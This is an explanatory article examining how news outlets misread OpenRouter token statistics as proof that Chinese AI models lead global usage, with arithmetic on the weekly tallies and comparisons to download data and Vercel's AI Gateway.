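Counting accounts shows how widely people have tried a model but is a poor measure of how much they use it. In Borri and colleagues' data, half of all accounts were active on three days or fewer. The median account used about 289,000 tokens in total, while the mean was 15.9 million, even after the researchers capped the most extreme values. An app's account also counts as one, however many users the app has.

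## How should claims that Chinese models lead world AI usage be read?

During 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter, measured in tokens. This doesn't establish that Chinese models now lead the world in AI use, the conclusion people most often draw from OpenRouter's figures. Most AI use takes place elsewhere, and OpenRouter has no data on which country's models lead there.

### From one platform to the whole world

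Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, an article for the Pakistani channel ARY News, reported that these models accounted for "nearly 30 percent of total global use of the technology". The figure comes from the State of AI study by Aubakirova and colleagues, which covers only OpenRouter. They found that Chinese open-weight models came close to 30% of tokens in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. Shah therefore presented a weekly peak on one platform as the usual share worldwide.

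Shah does give the 13% average further down, but compares it with 13.7% for "AI models from the rest of the world". In the study, 13.7% is the share of open-weight models from outside China. Closed models from outside China, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, had another 70%.

More recent news articles also present OpenRouter's figures as worldwide totals. China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) gives 62.22 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 14.2 trillion for American ones in the week of September 21–27. It names OpenRouter as the source but doesn't mention how much AI use happens elsewhere. In the Global Times article *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, Chu (2026) writes that "AI models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens" in the week of October 5–11. That was OpenRouter's total. Google alone was processing about 720 trillion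 tokens a week in May.

Yicai Global reported similar data more carefully in November, listing the kinds of use that OpenRouter leaves out and adding that the figures "cannot be directly equated with global market share".

These omissions also hide a lot of Chinese usage, probably including most use of Chinese models inside China. According to Shah's account of the State of AI study, China ranked only fourth among countries by tokens on OpenRouter, behind the United States, Singapore and Germany. Chinese models may well lead the world in usage, but OpenRouter's data can't show whether they do.

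### What the weekly tallies prove

Press reports usually compare a Chinese total with an American one, but these totals cover only some of the models on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's November figures, for example, cover the nine most-used models, six Chinese and three American.

The October figures appear to work the same way. According to Chu, the five leading models, all Chinese, processed 41, 12.2, 11.5, 8.84 and 8.28 trillion tokens, a total of 81.82 trillion. The Chinese total was 86.74 trillion, which leaves only 4.92 trillion for all other Chinese models combined. That is about right for a single model in ninth place, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked eighth with 5.02 trillion. Subtracting Claude's tokens from the American total of 18.97 trillion leaves about 7 trillion each for the models in sixth and seventh place, which also fits the ranking.

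The tokens of all the other models have no stated origin. In the week ending November 22, they came to:

210 − 111.16 − 19.21 = 79.63 trillion, or 38% of the total

Suppose that every one of those tokens went to an American model:

Chinese share: 111.16 ÷ 210 = 52.9%

US share: (19.21 + 79.63) ÷ 210 = 47.1%

Chinese models would still lead, so the nine named models are enough to prove that Chinese models processed most of OpenRouter's tokens that week. The same calculation is less conclusive for some earlier weeks.

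| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Named Chinese models | Named US models | No stated origin | Lowest possible Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 | 48.2% |
| September 21–27 | 146 | 62.2 | 14.2 | 69.6 | 42.6% |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 | 50.4% |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 | 52.9% |

The first row uses figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models probably led that week, but the figures for the named models alone do not prove it. To lead, American models would have needed about 90% of the 44 trillion tokens that went to other models, which is unlikely.

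CLSA's September estimates make it even less likely, since they give Chinese models 65% of tokens and American models 31%. In January the shares were 22% and 65%, according to Eastmoney's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLSA's research. If the September shares also held in the week of September 7–13, Chinese models had about 29 trillion of the 44 trillion tokens and American models about 14 trillion. Chinese models would then have led comfortably, and the tally of named models would have understated both countries' totals.

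The total for September 21–27 also comes from CLSA, which put weekly traffic at more than 146 trillion tokens by the end of the month. The third most-used model that week was Space Bunny Alpha, from an anonymous developer, with nearly 14 trillion tokens. China Daily reports speculation that the Chinese company MiniMax built it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this. If MiniMax did build it, the lowest possible Chinese share that week rises from about 43% to about 52%, so whether the named models are enough to prove a Chinese lead depends on who made Space Bunny Alpha.

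The November result also depends heavily on one model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 65 trillion tokens, nearly a third of the platform's total. If it had processed a fifth less, the named models' token counts would no longer have been enough to establish the order. Many of its tokens may also be cached text. Yicai Global reported that cache reads made up about 90% of the volume of an earlier version, V4.1-Flash, in September. At that rate, about 6.5 trillion of the newer model's tokens would be newly processed.

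Growth rates calculated from these tallies are even less reliable. Chu reports that in the October week Chinese usage grew by 51% while the whole platform grew by 3.6%. The Chinese tally therefore rose by about 29 trillion tokens, but the platform's total rose by only 6 trillion. DeepSeek's leading model gained about 15 trillion, so part of the rise was real. But when a model moves from tenth place to ninth, its entire volume enters the tally, not just its growth, so the tally can jump even if hardly anyone has changed models.

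A similar confusion produced a widely repeated figure in February. According to Aigazine, Chinese models accounted for 5.3 trillion of the about 8.7 trillion tokens used by the top ten models, or 61%. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) described this as a share of total token consumption. Demirer and colleagues found that the top ten had around 60% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. If that was still true in February, the Chinese models in the top ten had about 37% of all tokens on the platform.

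### Which US companies do the figures cover?

In mid-2026 a new version of the claim held that American companies mostly used Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the share at roughly 60% and attributes the figure to Bloomberg. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart note from a Chinese financial news site, gives 58%, with a peak of 63% in the first week of July.

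Both articles say that the figure covers US companies' tokens on OpenRouter. eWeek says so in its headline, but Wallstreetcn mentions the platform only in the text, under a headline about a surge in American companies' use of Chinese models. Sharing that headline alone makes the figure appear to describe American companies in general rather than OpenRouter's American customers.

The difference is large because most companies buy models outside OpenRouter. Even if it handled a tenth of US companies' tokens, 60% of those tokens would be only 6% of the companies' total. It is also unclear which companies count as American in these figures, though OpenRouter may go by billing location, as the State of AI study does.

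eWeek also names companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and the startup Lindy AI cut its costs by 90% when it moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's. These cases show that serious businesses have adopted Chinese models, but not how many have.

Other reports give very different figures for the Chinese share in February. Park, writing for Forkast, cites a CNBC investigation that put Chinese models at at least 30% of "enterprise token volume" on OpenRouter in every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%. Chu, apparently also drawing on CNBC, gives 6–13% for the month. These figures and the 61% for the top ten models probably cover different groups of customers or models, but the articles don't define the groups well enough to reconcile them.

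Figures can also lose their original meaning as writers repeat them. eWeek reports that 80% of developers worldwide who use open-source tools build with Chinese models. A blog post, *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, also gives a figure of "around 80%", but for US AI startups that use open-source models. If both figures come from the same finding, at least one of the articles describes it wrongly.

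### Is OpenRouter representative?

The State of AI study is partly responsible for the confusion. Aubakirova and colleagues write in their introduction that OpenRouter captures a "representative cross-section" of how people use language models, and they later call it a "representative lens", citing its global scale and diversity. But in their limitations section, they describe the data as "only a partial view of the broader ecosystem" and note that business use and locally hosted models fall largely outside it.

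The limitations section is the better guide, because a dataset's size and diversity do not remove selection bias. Demirer and colleagues use the data to study how often the leading models change and how customers respond to new ones. They do not treat the shares in their data as representative of the global market.

TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, makes the criticism more bluntly, calling the rankings "unrepresentative of broader market adoption" because developers who want a closed model usually go straight to its maker. That fits what economists have found about who uses OpenRouter. But the digest overstates this by adding that the major laboratories do not offer their models through OpenRouter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the platform's most-used model in the week of September 7–13.

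Some analysts accept the token figures but question what people infer from them. Zhong Xinlong, who directs AI research at a Chinese industry institute, told China Daily that high usage does not necessarily mean technological leadership or commercial success. *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage* attributes much of the Chinese lead to price. It calls agents "token gluttons" and argues that a 170-fold price difference is decisive when a job needs enormous numbers of tokens. On this view, the lead shows which models people choose for high-volume work but is weak evidence of which models they consider best.

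The data are still well worth using, because few other public sources offer the same information. Demirer and colleagues point out that OpenRouter offers nearly every model available through an API, so its data can show usage shifting from one developer's models to another's. The data also record what customers did, while most earlier research on business use relied on surveys.

OpenRouter's data also shows changes early. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about a trillion tokens within 24 hours of its release on September 10, according to Yicai Global. An annual survey would take months to show that. Tunguz, the venture capitalist, writes that OpenRouter's data "is not the whole AI economy", but considers it close to the part of the market where developers can switch models quickly and compare prices daily.

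That advantage also biases the data. Customers who can switch with one line of code will move to a cheaper model sooner than a bank with a two-year contract. A shift on OpenRouter may therefore be an early sign of a wider one, or it may never reach slower-moving customers, and only data from outside the platform can distinguish the two.

### Comparing OpenRouter with other sources

Downloads of open-weight models are one such source. *The ATOM Report* compares download counts from Hugging Face with OpenRouter's figures for the ten most-used open models each month. In both, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion total downloads (about 56% of all those counted) and American models had 723 million (about 36%). The change was larger on OpenRouter, where the Chinese share of tokens among the ten leading open models rose from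 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

Chinese companies rank differently by downloads than by OpenRouter usage. Qwen accounts for about four-fifths of downloads of Chinese models, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares on OpenRouter in January 2026. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published by Interconnects, the newsletter behind the ATOM Report, compares the downloads of newer developers such as MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai to "a rounding error". Yet models from those three companies topped OpenRouter's chart in February.

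Model size explains much of the difference between download counts and OpenRouter usage. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which people can run themselves, while OpenRouter's customers mostly use larger ones. Because the two sources are biased in different ways, their agreement that Chinese models lead among open models is good evidence that the lead is real.

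Downloads don't measure how much people use a model, and they have other serious flaws. Interconnects calls them "a very noisy metric", though the best available. Automated software tests can download the same model repeatedly. Download counts also exclude closed models, so they can't show whether people use Chinese models more than ChatGPT.

AI Gateway, a router run by the web-hosting company Vercel, provides a closer comparison because it also counts tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models had about 11% of AI Gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. On OpenRouter, they already had 48% in the week of April 13.

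AI Gateway's data therefore support the claim that open-weight models are gaining ground, but not that their share is as large as it is on OpenRouter. Chinese open-weight models had at most 29% of AI Gateway's tokens in June, since that figure covers open-weight models from every country. A few weeks later, Chinese models had about 60% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter. Vercel's customers are self-selected too, so neither figure can represent American business as a whole.

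For this reason, careful writers rely more on changes in share than on the share itself. If OpenRouter's customers favor cheap models by about the same amount every week, a rising Chinese share still means Chinese models are gaining. But this only works if the mix of customers and tasks stays roughly the same.

Chinese models' gain in share on OpenRouter probably hasn't come mainly from customers switching their existing work to them. Traffic grew about 29-fold in the year to November 2026, so even if every customer from a year earlier still sent the same requests, those would make up only 3.4% of the total. The rest comes from new customers or from new work by old ones, so part of the Chinese gain may reflect who joined and what they built. Following the same accounts over time and comparing similar tasks would show how many customers switched.

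### Rewriting a headline

A sound claim about OpenRouter names the platform, the dates and the unit, and makes clear whether a percentage is an average or a peak. Shah's claim that Chinese open-source models accounted for nearly 30% of total global use could become:

In the year to November 2025, open-weight models from China averaged about 13% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a platform used mainly by software developers. Their share came close to 30% in some weeks.

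The new version is less dramatic, but the change is still large. In late 2024, the same models had as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens.
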